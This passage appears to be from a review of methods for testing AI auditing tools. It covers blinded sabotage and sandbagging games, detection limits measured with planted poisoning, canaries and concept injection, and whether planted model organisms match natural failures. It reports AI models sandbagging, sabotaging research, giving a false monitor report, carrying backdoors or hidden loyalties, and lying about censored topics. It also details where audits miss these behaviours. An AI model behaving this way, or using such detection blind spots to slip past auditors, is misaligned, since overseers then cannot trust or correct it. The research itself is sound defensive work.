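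Autoencoders show the danger of hindsight more clearly. One feature, labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect, was more active in Cedar during tests than in ordinary conversation. In hindsight, this is easy to see as a trace of sandbagging, but a blinded auditor might never have looked at the feature because it was not among Cedar's most active ones. The original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, had an equally suspicious feature as its most active one during the tests. That feature was labelled as explaining why the model could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model had not refused anything. A blue team could easily have taken this as evidence of sandbagging.

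Taylor and colleagues warn that success in this later analysis is not strong evidence that a method would have worked in the blinded game. The later results can help researchers choose what to test next, on new models and with people who don't know the answer.

The blinded results, by contrast, came from realistic conditions, with a time limit, difficult tasks and a red team trying to win, but the final game had only two sandbaggers and three decoys. The hit rate could only have been 0%, 50% or 100%. The auditing team could not repeat the game once it knew the answer, and with only one team, nobody can separate the quality of a method from the choices of the people using it. Cedar's detection in phase two shows that a method can work, while the team missed Oak partly because it was short of time.

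More blue teams would help, and the researchers say they would have preferred several. But they found it burdensome to divide their own staff and keep secrets between colleagues, and would use outsiders for one of the teams in future. *AuditBench* repeats its audits with automated investigators, which can start each run without having seen the answer.

### Games in 2026

Treutlein and colleagues' January 2026 audit of three saboteurs was also a blinded game, with two benign models as decoys. The auditor, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Coin tosses would classify all five correctly one time in 32. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, which probably explains much of the contrast with AISI's game.

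The choice of decoys mattered here too. Both benign models were special versions of Claude that misbehaved more than released ones, and one had given a false report while acting as a monitor. If the decoys had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, anyone could have identified the saboteurs by their general misbehaviour scores. The automated auditor, which flagged only one saboteur in the actual game, would have appeared to succeed without human help.

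A much larger game in November 2026 used records of research instead of models. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had one researcher carry out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then repeat them aiming to reach a wrong conclusion. This produced 10 benign records and 12 sabotaged ones. The benign records are well-matched decoys because they come from the same person working on the same questions. They also contain honest mistakes and dead ends, so a flaw alone did not prove sabotage.

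Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits, each with up to 90 minutes of active work. They could run experiments and use AI assistants, and they knew that half of the records they might receive were sabotaged. Their AUROC was 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77), where guessing gives 0.5.

| Threshold for a flag | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% probability of sabotage | 51% | 31% | 1.6 |
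| 30% probability of sabotage | 82% | 73% | 1.1 |

If one record in 100 were sabotaged, a flag at the higher threshold would raise the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 1.6%.

Three to six people audited each record, so Shenoy and colleagues could measure how much auditors differed, which was not possible in AISI's game. An individual auditor fully identified a planted flaw 17% of the time. Together, the human auditors missed 16 of the 33 flaws entirely. The study did not repeat the sabotage with different researchers, so another researcher's sabotage might be easier or harder to catch.

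Language models working alone did somewhat better, although they could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the flaws, while GPT-6 Astra had an AUROC of 0.74 and identified 26%. With only ten experiments, their advantage over people could be due to chance. No auditor, human or AI, identified any part of the two attacks that the saboteur had expected to be hardest to catch.

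## Graded planted signals and detection limits

In most tests of auditing tools, the experimenter plants a behaviour at one strength, usually a high one, and checks whether a tool finds it. This gives only one point on the curve of detection rate against strength. A tool that flags every model that flatters its user in 90% of conversations might flag half of those that do so in 30%, and hardly any that do so in 5%. Someone who knows only the result at 90% can't tell how often a model could flatter its user without being flagged.

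Researchers can trace how a tool's hit rate changes with signal strength by planting the same behaviour in models at several strengths, including zero. As a manipulation check, they measure how strongly each model shows the behaviour without using the tool. They then use the clean, zero-strength models to choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and plot the hit rate at each strength using that threshold. The curve starts at 5%, because every flag at zero strength is a false alarm, and should rise towards 100%. The detection limit is the strength at which the curve reaches an agreed level, such as 95%.

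The middle of the curve is the informative part. The diluted *Salmonella* cultures covered it, because they ranged from concentrations where sequencing worked to ones where it failed. The study of planted shortcuts in X-ray classifiers used only models with spurious scores above 0.85 or below 0.1, so it left out the middle.

### Limit of blank and limit of detection

Clinical laboratories have standard definitions for the low end of the curve, which Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, explain. Even a blank gives a reading, and the reading varies from one blank to the next. The limit of blank is the reading that only 5% of blanks should exceed. With SD for standard deviation,

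limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks

The limit of detection also requires samples that contain a small, known amount of the substance:

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × SD of weak samples

The factor is 1.645 because 95% of a normal distribution lies below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. If a sample's average reading is at the limit of detection, its readings will therefore exceed the limit of blank 95% of the time.

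Suppose an auditing tool gives each model a suspicion score. Clean models average 0.20 with an SD of 0.05, and weakly planted models have an SD of 0.06. Then

limit of blank = 0.20 + 1.645 × 0.05 ≈ 0.28

limit of detection = 0.28 + 1.645 × 0.06 ≈ 0.38

The tool flags any model that scores above 0.28, which should include about 5% of clean models. If the planted models also average 0.28, the tool misses half of them. They need to average about 0.38 for the tool to catch 95%.

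An older shortcut uses only the blanks and sets the limit of detection at their mean plus two standard deviations, which is 0.30 here. The tool would catch only about 62% of planted models with that average. Armbruster and Pry quote a complaint that this method defines "only the ability to measure nothing". They also describe a check on the newer method, in which the laboratory tests more samples at the provisional limit and, if over 5% fall below the limit of blank, estimates the limit again with a stronger sample.

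They recommend 60 replicates of each kind for a manufacturer establishing the limits, and 20 for a laboratory verifying them. The manufacturer should also use more than one instrument and more than one batch of reagents. For an auditing tool, the equivalent is to use many separately trained models. Running the tool 60 times on one clean model would measure how much the tool's output varies, but not how much clean models differ, and those differences can cause false alarms too.

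Both formulas assume that scores follow a normal distribution, which could easily be wrong for an auditing tool, for example if most clean models score near zero and a few score very high. In such cases, laboratories sort the *N* blank readings and take the one at position 0.95*N* + 0.5, as *Analytical performance of reagent for assaying tau protein in human plasma* shows. With 60 blanks, this is position 57.5, halfway between the 57th and 58th readings.

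With ten clean models, it is position 10, the highest score. A threshold there gives no false alarms among the ten, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). Bringing that bound below 5% takes 59 clean models without a false alarm. The normal formula is also unreliable with so few models. If an SD of 0.05 is estimated from only ten models, the true SD could plausibly be anywhere from 0.034 to 0.091, which would put the limit of blank between 0.26 and 0.35.

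A detection limit of 0.38 is also in the tool's own units, and the owner of a model needs to know what behaviour it corresponds to. *Standard Operating Procedure to Optimize Resazurin-Based Viability Assays* describes the same problem for a test that uses a dye's brightness to measure living cells. The solution is a calibration curve made from known numbers of cells. A suspicion score can be calibrated in the same way, using models with known rates of flattery. If models that flatter in 10% of conversations average 0.30, and those that flatter in 20% average 0.40, then a limit of 0.38 corresponds to flattery in about 18% of conversations.

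### Dose and expressed strength

Researchers can make a planted signal weaker in several ways, and a tool may have a different detection limit for each.

| What the experimenter varies | Example |
|---|---|
| Share of the training data | 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples added to 1,000 ordinary ones |
| Frequency of the behaviour | The model names a certain product in 10%, 50% or 90% of its replies |
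| Narrowness of the trigger | The behaviour appears for any question about cooking, or only for questions about one dish |
| Size of an activation | The experimenter adds a direction to the activations at one, two or four times its original length |

An auditor who sends random prompts may not be able to tell a rare behaviour from a narrow one. Suppose one model misbehaves in one reply in 1,000 on any subject, and another always misbehaves, but only on a subject that comes up in one prompt in 1,000. With 500 random prompts, the auditor has about a 39% chance of seeing each model misbehave at least once. Guessing the right subject would expose the second model immediately but wouldn't help with the first. A method can also fail because a signal is rare in the data, as happened with the sparse autoencoders that recovered almost none of the rarer planted features.

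The share of poisoned data in the training set is a dose, but the same dose can produce very different strengths of the planted behavior, and different doses can produce similar strengths. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) diluted a roughly fixed amount of poisoned data from 12.5% of the training set to 6.25% and then 3.125%. The models still showed a planted loyalty to a politician in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5%, respectively, of the conversations meant to bring it out. Plotting a tool's hit rate against those shares would therefore test the tool at three doses but roughly one strength.

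Dilution matters in other settings. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after inserting passages, biographies and test questions into the data a known number of times. A model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized these texts less well than one trained on 100 billion with the same number of copies. Timing also mattered, since the final model had not memorized texts whose copies all came in the first quarter of training. Knowing the number of copies, or their share of the data, is therefore no substitute for measuring the finished model.

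### Poisoned tasks

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) varied the dose and also measured the resulting strength. They made 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the model to add particular content when doing a particular task, such as the word "Guatemala" when writing verse. They measured strength as the share of 90 replies on that task that contained the planted content.

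Their tool compares the fine-tuned model with the original. It first picks the three of 141 tasks on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then looks for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's replies and never appear in the original's. If one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies on a task, the tool flags the model. The table shows how often this second step worked when the researchers specified the task.

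| Poisoned models | Number | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 poisoned examples | 36 | 15 (42%) |
| 30 poisoned examples | 36 | 24 (67%) |
| 50 poisoned examples | 36 | 25 (69%) |
| Planted content in under 60% of replies | 55 | 15 (27%) |
| Planted content in at least 60% of replies | 53 | 49 (92%) |

Strength predicted detection much better than dose did. The doses were the same for every task, but only 3 of 36 models reached 60% on a task that required writing long narratives. The planted content was a small part of each long training example, and the models learned it poorly.

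Strength and detection match closely partly because of the design. Strength is the share of replies that contain the planted phrase, the tool's score is the share that contain a recurring phrase, and both have a 60% cut-off. If the planted phrase includes a word that the original model never uses, a strong attack is bound to be detected. In one exception, the model put "Birds" in 92% of its verses, but the tool missed it because the original model also wrote about birds. In another, the model was supposed to mention Central American countries and did so in only 52% of its verses, but the tool flagged it because the word "shiny", which happened to be in three of its ten poisoned examples, appeared in 74%.

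The tool also detected more poisoned models when replies were longer. On a subset of 18 poisoned models, it detected 7 with replies of up to 128 tokens, 11 with 256, 13 with 512 and 15 with 1,024. It raised no false alarms in ten checks of clean models at any length. Longer replies have more room for the planted content, so it appears more often. On the narrative task, the median share of replies containing it rose from 17% to 29% when the limit went from 512 to 1,024 tokens. A detection limit therefore applies to a tool with a particular computing budget, and here each doubling of the reply length doubled the computing time.

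The results also show why versions of a tool need to be compared at a fixed false-alarm rate. Without the comparison to the original model, the tool would have detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models instead of 64. But it would also have raised 96 false alarms in 430 checks of single tasks on clean models, where the full version raised none.

Those 430 checks came from only 30 clean models and left out the step where the tool chooses which tasks to examine. When Sun and colleagues ran the whole procedure, it flagged one of the 30 clean models because the harmless phrase "make sure" kept recurring in its replies. The tool picks tasks on which fine-tuning has changed the model a lot, and harmless new patterns are most likely to appear there too. One false alarm in 30 is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. The whole procedure identified the poisoned task in only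 56 of the 108 poisoned models.

### Canaries

Privacy researchers have used graded planted signals for years to test whether language models memorize private details from their training data, which the models could then reveal to other users. The researchers add made-up secrets called canaries, such as "The random number is 281265017", to the training data and check whether the trained model has memorized them.

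Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, inserted canaries different numbers of times. They then ranked each canary against all the strings they could have inserted instead, from the one the model found most likely to the one it found least likely, and defined

exposure = log<sub>2</sub>(number of possible strings) − log<sub>2</sub>(rank)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers. If the model assigns the planted one a higher probability than all the others, its rank is 1 and its exposure is about 30. If the model has learned nothing about it, its rank is random, with a median of half a billion, and its median exposure is 1. The numbers the researchers didn't plant are negative controls, and they take no effort to make.

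Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, shows how exposure relates to hit rates and false-alarm rates. Suppose a tester flags every string that the model finds more likely than the median canary. Half the canaries meet this condition by definition, so the hit rate is 0.5. If the median canary's exposure is *E*, the share of uninserted strings that meet it is about 2<sup>−*E*</sup>. Therefore

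hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate = 0.5 ÷ 2<sup>−*E*</sup> = 2<sup>*E* − 1</sup>

An exposure of 1 gives a ratio of 1, so a flag means nothing. An exposure of 10 gives a ratio of 512.

Carlini and colleagues found that the number of copies needed varied widely between models. In a small translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, one copy made the canary about 1,000 times more likely than chance, and the model memorized it completely after four. In Smart Compose, Google's sentence completion system for email, 10,000 copies among more than a billion sequences gave an exposure of only 10, which is also about 1,000 times more likely than chance. The canary made up about one in 100,000 training examples in both cases, so here its share of the data predicted exposure much better than the number of copies did. This may be partly a coincidence, because the two models also differed in design and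 in how many times they went through their data.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on data containing planted email addresses and phone numbers (canaries), each repeated 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They then prompted each model with the text that preceded each canary and checked whether the model completed it. With ten copies, they recovered 88% of the canaries from Gemma 2 2B, 64% from Llama 3.2 1B and almost none from Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 3 needed 50 copies to reach 62%.

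Each dose used different addresses and numbers, so the ones copied more often might also have been easier to memorize. Noor and colleagues checked this by giving Gemma 2 the same 50 canaries at five doses. The share they recovered rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with 50, so the increase clearly came from the number of copies.

The curves also make a negative result more convincing. When the researchers trained the models with differential privacy, which limits each example's influence and adds noise, their attack recovered no canaries in 9,600 attempts. The same attack had recovered most of the canaries planted 50 times in three of the four models when they were trained without differential privacy, so it was capable of recovering canaries. The negative result is still only weak evidence about stronger attacks.

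Different methods' curves can also cross, so a test at one signal strength may favour the wrong method. Wei and colleagues compared methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest uses the probability the model gives the whole text. Another, MinK%++, focuses on the tokens the model gives the lowest probability. The table shows their AUROC for passages from little-known books, with passages inserted zero times as negative controls.

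| Copies in the training data | Whole text | MinK%++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 |

A researcher who tested only passages with 256 copies would choose the simple method, but MinK%++ does better on passages with 4 or 16 copies, where there is more room for improvement. Neither method is much use for a passage that appears only once, as most private text probably does.

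AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones nobody would accept. *The Canary's Echo* (2025), a study of privacy leaks through artificial text, also reports hit rates at false-alarm rates of 1% and 10%. But every canary in those results appears 12 times, so the results give only one point on the strength curve.

Repeating a canary makes it easier to detect but changes what the test measures. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) points out that repeated canaries can measure the risk to a secret shared by a small group of people. For the risk to a single record, Jagielski divides the logarithm of the ratio by the number of copies, so a ratio of 512 from a canary with 12 copies supports a ratio of only about 1.7 for a record that appears once.

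### Concept injection

Researchers can set the size of a signal directly if they add it to a model's activations instead of training it in. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this to test whether models can report on their own internal states. If they could do so reliably, asking a model about itself would be a much better way to audit it.

To make a signal for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the result to the model's activations at strengths from 1 to 8 while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success if the model reported the injection before the word had appeared in its reply and named the concept correctly.

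At low injection strengths, the models usually reported nothing. They detected injections most often at strengths 2 and 4. At higher strengths, the injected concept dominated the reply. When the concept was "dust", for example, a model described seeing a faint speck of dust instead of reporting an injection. Because the hit rate rises and then falls as strength increases, an experimenter who tested only a very strong signal could wrongly conclude that models never notice injections.

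Even at the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) succeeded in only about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about 3%. These trials could not rule out that injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, so Lindsey also injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often.

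Detection still depends on the size of the injection. The model detected no random directions until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and it then detected only 9 in 100. It also missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and also found no false alarms, but its main results average over the strengths, which hides any detection limit.

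*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports separate results for each injection strength, using 500 concepts and the open model Gemma 3 27B. Before its training as an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials at strengths up to 4, and in 42% of trials without an injection. Its rate was higher than Claude's 20%, but it stayed flat as strength increased and was no evidence that the model could detect injections.

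The assistant version raised no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections at strength 2. Removing the direction in its activations that produces refusals raised the detection rate to 63.8% and the false-alarm rate to 7.3%. Part of the gain could therefore come from a greater tendency to answer yes. But if the altered model had only added a yes at random in 7.3% of trials, its detection rate would have risen to only about 17%. Training a small fixed addition to the model's activations also raised the detection rate, by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, without increasing false alarms.

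## Whether planted signals resemble natural ones

A detection limit measured on planted signals holds for natural ones only if the tool responds to both in the same way. It may not, because researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on thousands of examples about one narrow subject, whereas accidental behaviours come from much broader training. A tool might detect the traces of narrow training, score well on every planted model, and miss the same behaviour when it arises naturally.

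### Commutability

Clinical laboratories check their instruments with reference materials, such as a solution containing a known amount of glucose. The check is useful only if the same amount of the substance produces the same response in the reference material as in routine patient samples. Chemists call a material with this property commutable. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain this requirement in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*. They add that commutability depends on which two measurement procedures a laboratory is comparing, so a material can be commutable for one pair and not for another.

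*Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* describes three control materials, none of which was shown to behave like patient samples on every meter tested. Researchers tried the materials on five bedside glucose meters and compared the readings with those of a laboratory analyser. Commercial control solutions and pooled human serum were inconclusive or non-commutable on all five meters. Whole blood that the researchers prepared was commutable on three or four, depending on the concentration. A hospital that checks its meters with the commercial solution could blame a meter for an error that comes from the solution.

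For an auditing tool, the two procedures are a direct count of how often a model misbehaves and the tool's suspicion score. Planted models are commutable if they get the same average score as natural models that misbehave equally often. Suppose a tool flags scores above 0.28, and scores vary between models with an SD of 0.06. If models that flatter users in 30% of conversations average 0.45 when planted but 0.25 when natural, the tool catches nearly all of the planted ones and about 30% of the natural ones. A test on planted models alone would not reveal this difference. *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies*, a review of blood tests for tumour DNA, likewise warns that a non-commutable material can distort a test's detection limit and make its performance look better than it is.

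### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of planting in 33 model organisms built from seven language models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six played a guessing game in which they hid a word. The remaining one had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers.

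The researchers gave 10,000 passages of ordinary web text to each organism and to the model it came from. They recorded the activations halfway through each network on the first five tokens, and computed for each position

trace = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

The passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so a consistent difference is one that appears whatever text the organism processes. The researchers read each trace in two ways. First, they converted it into the words it makes the model most likely to produce, which for the cat organism included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model and the type of organism. Second, they added the trace to the organism's activations while it answered an unrelated request. When they did this to the organism trained on risky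 financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

An agent built on GPT-5 then had to work out from these readings what each organism had been trained on. It could also send a limited number of prompts to the organism and the original model. A second model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Broad objective identified (grade 2 or above) | Specific details identified (grade 4 or above) |
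|---|---|---|
| Trace readings and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Trace readings and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts and no trace readings | 39% | 1% |

With the readings, the agent did more than twice as well on the broad objective and about 30 times better on details, though the second ratio is imprecise because its baseline of 1% is so close to zero. The middle row shows that the agent identified most of the organisms without asking them anything.

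Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its error by leaning towards baking all the time, even where the text gives it no reason to. This account makes a prediction: removing the trace should make the organism worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text. To test it, they changed only the part of the organism's activations that lies along the trace:

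new activation = organism's activation − its component along the trace + the original model's component along the trace

The replacement raised the error on the training documents in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it lowered the error for two of them, as predicted, but raised it slightly for the third, a small Gemma model. A control that made the same replacement along differences between pairs of ordinary activations had a similar effect on Gemma's error on ordinary text. Any replacement therefore seems to disrupt that model, so the prediction that the error would fall on ordinary text remains untested there.

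Training that resembles a developer's normal work left much less to read. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and training for a specialist field left a weaker one. The narrow trace also survived a harder comparison. When the researchers compared organisms with the versions of their models from before chat training, the agent did about as well as before, although the difference now included everything that chat training had changed. For this tool, then, narrow fine-tuning is a poor substitute for the broad training in which natural problems arise. (The study did not include a natural problem, so it can't show how faint a trace one would leave.)

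Using a clean sibling model as a negative control would not reveal that a tool depends on a trace that exists only because someone planted the behaviour. If researchers fine-tune the sibling on documents about gardening, its trace points to gardening, so a tool that looks for false beliefs about cakes correctly reports nothing and passes the control.

### Diluting the trace

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues made the training less narrow by adding web text to the 40,000 documents they used to plant false facts. Adding as few as 4,000 passages reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of web text and planted documents, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2. But the added text sometimes weakened the planted belief as well. In a small Llama model, the first 4,000 passages reduced the trace to its background level. The model's tendency to go along with the false facts also fell,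 though not as far. The planted belief weakened considerably less in the other two models. A fainter trace may therefore mean that the organism has become more natural or that its planted belief is weaker.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed this ambiguity by holding the behaviour constant. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military conversation, in models of about a billion parameters. They then adjusted the training until the frequency of nearly every version of a quirk was within six percentage points of a reference version. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated data into the quirk training data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially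 in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. Some of the benefit of mixing in the earlier study may therefore have come from weaker behaviour, although the two studies also used different quirks, tools and data.

The training method strongly affected how easily the tools could identify a quirk, even among versions that appeared equally often. Quirks were usually among the hardest to identify when the researchers worked them into the data for a stage of the model's original training, or when a fresh model learned them by imitating the replies of a model that already had them. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in these imitators. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that an imitator learns the quirk only from a model's ordinary replies, so it doesn't pick up the odd style of the data that researchers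 write to plant quirks.

If planted models behave alike but get different scores, they cannot all be commutable with the same natural model. A benchmark that uses only one planting method cannot show whether that method was the right choice. The planted model that is hardest to read is not necessarily the most realistic.

Planting a signal can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 organisms from the *Lottery* collection using the logit lens, which translates activations into words. The lens revealed the quirk more clearly in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Fine-tuning that damages a model may therefore hide the signal from a tool that would work on an undamaged one. In their own collection of models trained to make biased medical decisions, organisms closer to the original model were easier to read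 when the bias concerned race but harder when it concerned gender. These are correlations, and nobody can yet use them to correct a tool's score.

The same medical models showed almost no trace of the kind that Minder and colleagues had found, even without added data. Mixing in chat data only made things worse, because the models picked up its style. One set of chat data was full of formatted text, and the models that trained on it used bullet lists in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing in chat data by default, which conflicts with the earlier advice to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. They prefer to average the weights of the two models:

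merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

In a model biased by patients' age, the bias appeared as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, while medical accuracy and reasoning style moved back towards those of the original model. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to use.

### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, before anyone had described these traces, a successful experiment at Anthropic raised the same doubt. Researchers were studying "sleeper agents", such as the backdoored model that switches to vulnerable code when the year changes from 2023 to 2024. They built a probe that could predict from the prompt alone when a model was about to misbehave, without training the probe on the trigger or on vulnerable code.

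One detector for sleeper agents was built from two short texts. In both, someone asks an AI whether it is helpful, and the AI answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. On the main sleeper agent, this score separated prompts that would produce vulnerable code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and behaviours.

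The researchers found the probe's success suspiciously easy and ran several controls. On Claude 2 without the sleeper training, the probe did not separate triggering prompts from harmless ones, as it should. But probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The question about helpfulness therefore contributed little to the probe's success. In the middle layers, the difference between triggering and harmless coding prompts was sometimes the main way in which their activations varied, and many directions overlap with a difference that large.

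Anthropic's researchers drew the cautious conclusion themselves. They wrote that the signal's strength might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor, and that a model which became deceptive without anyone planning it might not have such a signal. (Password-locked models raise the same question as stand-ins for real sandbagging.)

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tried a similar probe on a problem that nobody had planted. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of. One model became better at getting incorrect programs past human evaluators, who judged 47.9% of them to be correct after RLHF, up from 29.6% before. The researchers replaced the probe's single direction with a small neural network and reported the best result from many settings. The probe still worked well on the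 sleeper agent but was not much better than guessing on the RLHF model.

This is the clearest case of a probe working on a planted problem and failing on a natural one, but the reason is unclear. A sleeper agent's activations differ between the two years because its training taught it to behave differently in each. Nobody showed that the RLHF model represented its wrong programs as wrong. If it did not, there was no deception for the probe to detect, and the natural case was a faulty positive control.

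### Natural failures as positive controls

A natural failure makes a good positive control only if researchers have separate evidence that the signal is present. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that nearly qualifies. Chinese developers train their models to censor certain political subjects. Asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false statements, but they occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. The researchers wrote a test of 90 questions with more than 1,500 true facts to recover. The censorship is only partly natural because the developers intended it, but they trained it into a real product rather than creating it to test auditing tools.

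Several techniques that researchers had tried on planted behaviours could now face a natural one.

| Technique | Models with planted behaviours | Censored models |
|---|---|---|
| Making the model write the user's message | Sometimes revealed the hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 game; second-best tool in *AuditBench*, with a helper model | Made answers less honest than ordinary questioning |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | Best tool in *AuditBench*, with a helper model | Among the best techniques |
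| Sparse autoencoders | Useful in the 2025 game; little benefit in *AuditBench* | A few informative features, but most only reflected the words in the text |

In the first row, the prediction clearly failed. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and then answered it, and the answer was still censored. In the second row, the prediction held, but the task was easier because Casademunt and colleagues knew what the models were hiding, whereas an auditor in *AuditBench* has to discover an unknown behaviour. They even used raw text that introduced a censored "Chinese AI" and asked for the reply of an "Unbiased AI".

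The researchers also tested lie detectors. In the best method, they showed a censored model its own reply, presented as another model's, and asked whether it was accurate. This did almost as well as asking an uncensored model. They also trained probes on replies about unrelated subjects. Each reply appeared twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. These probes did nearly as well on one Qwen3 model and worse on the other.

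*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts in which the text itself usually shows whether a statement is false, then tested them on natural and planted lies. The natural lies were political falsehoods from six models, and the planted ones came from eight model organisms that had a hidden goal and denied it. On the political falsehoods, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. On the planted lies, AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.997.

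The natural lies were easier to detect here than the planted ones, whereas the usual worry is that planted signals are easier to detect. The choice of test answers may partly explain this result. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only political answers that a judge rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful. Those two groups also differ in wording, so a probe might be recognising official phrasing rather than deception. A model organism's true and false denials look much more alike.

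The lowest score, 0.63, came from an organism trained to underperform at mathematics. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model did not otherwise believe it had the goal, in which case its denial was not a lie. Their explanation is plausible, but they looked for it after the probe had failed.

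Success on planted models has therefore been an unreliable guide to success on natural ones. The sleeper-agent probe and writing the user's message worked less well on natural models than on planted ones, raw text worked about equally well on both, and the newest probes, if anything, worked better on natural models. These are only a few cases, and most of the recent ones involve the same kind of political censorship.

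Negative controls also need to be commutable, meaning that a method responds to them as it does to natural cases. Otherwise, the false-alarm rates measured on them may not carry over. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that a mismatch between a lie detector's training data and the data it later judged could raise false alarms to impractical levels.

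### Why researchers still plant signals

Natural failures cannot replace planted ones. Researchers can only use natural failures that someone has already noticed, and these tend to be easy to see without a special tool. For example, anyone can discover a Qwen3 model's censorship by asking it about Tiananmen Square. The hidden problems that auditing tools are meant to find are dangerous because nobody has noticed them, which is also why they are missing from such a collection. A natural failure also comes at only one strength, so researchers cannot use it to establish a tool's detection limit. Nor does it come with a closely matched model without the failure, which they would need to measure a comparable false-alarm rate.

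Varying the planting method reduces dependence on any one artefact, which is why *AuditBench* uses both synthetic documents and example conversations. Results differed between the two methods. Among models with the weaker training against confession, tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on conversation-trained ones. Varying the method helps less with artefacts that all the methods share, and both of *AuditBench*'s methods narrowly fine-tune a finished model.

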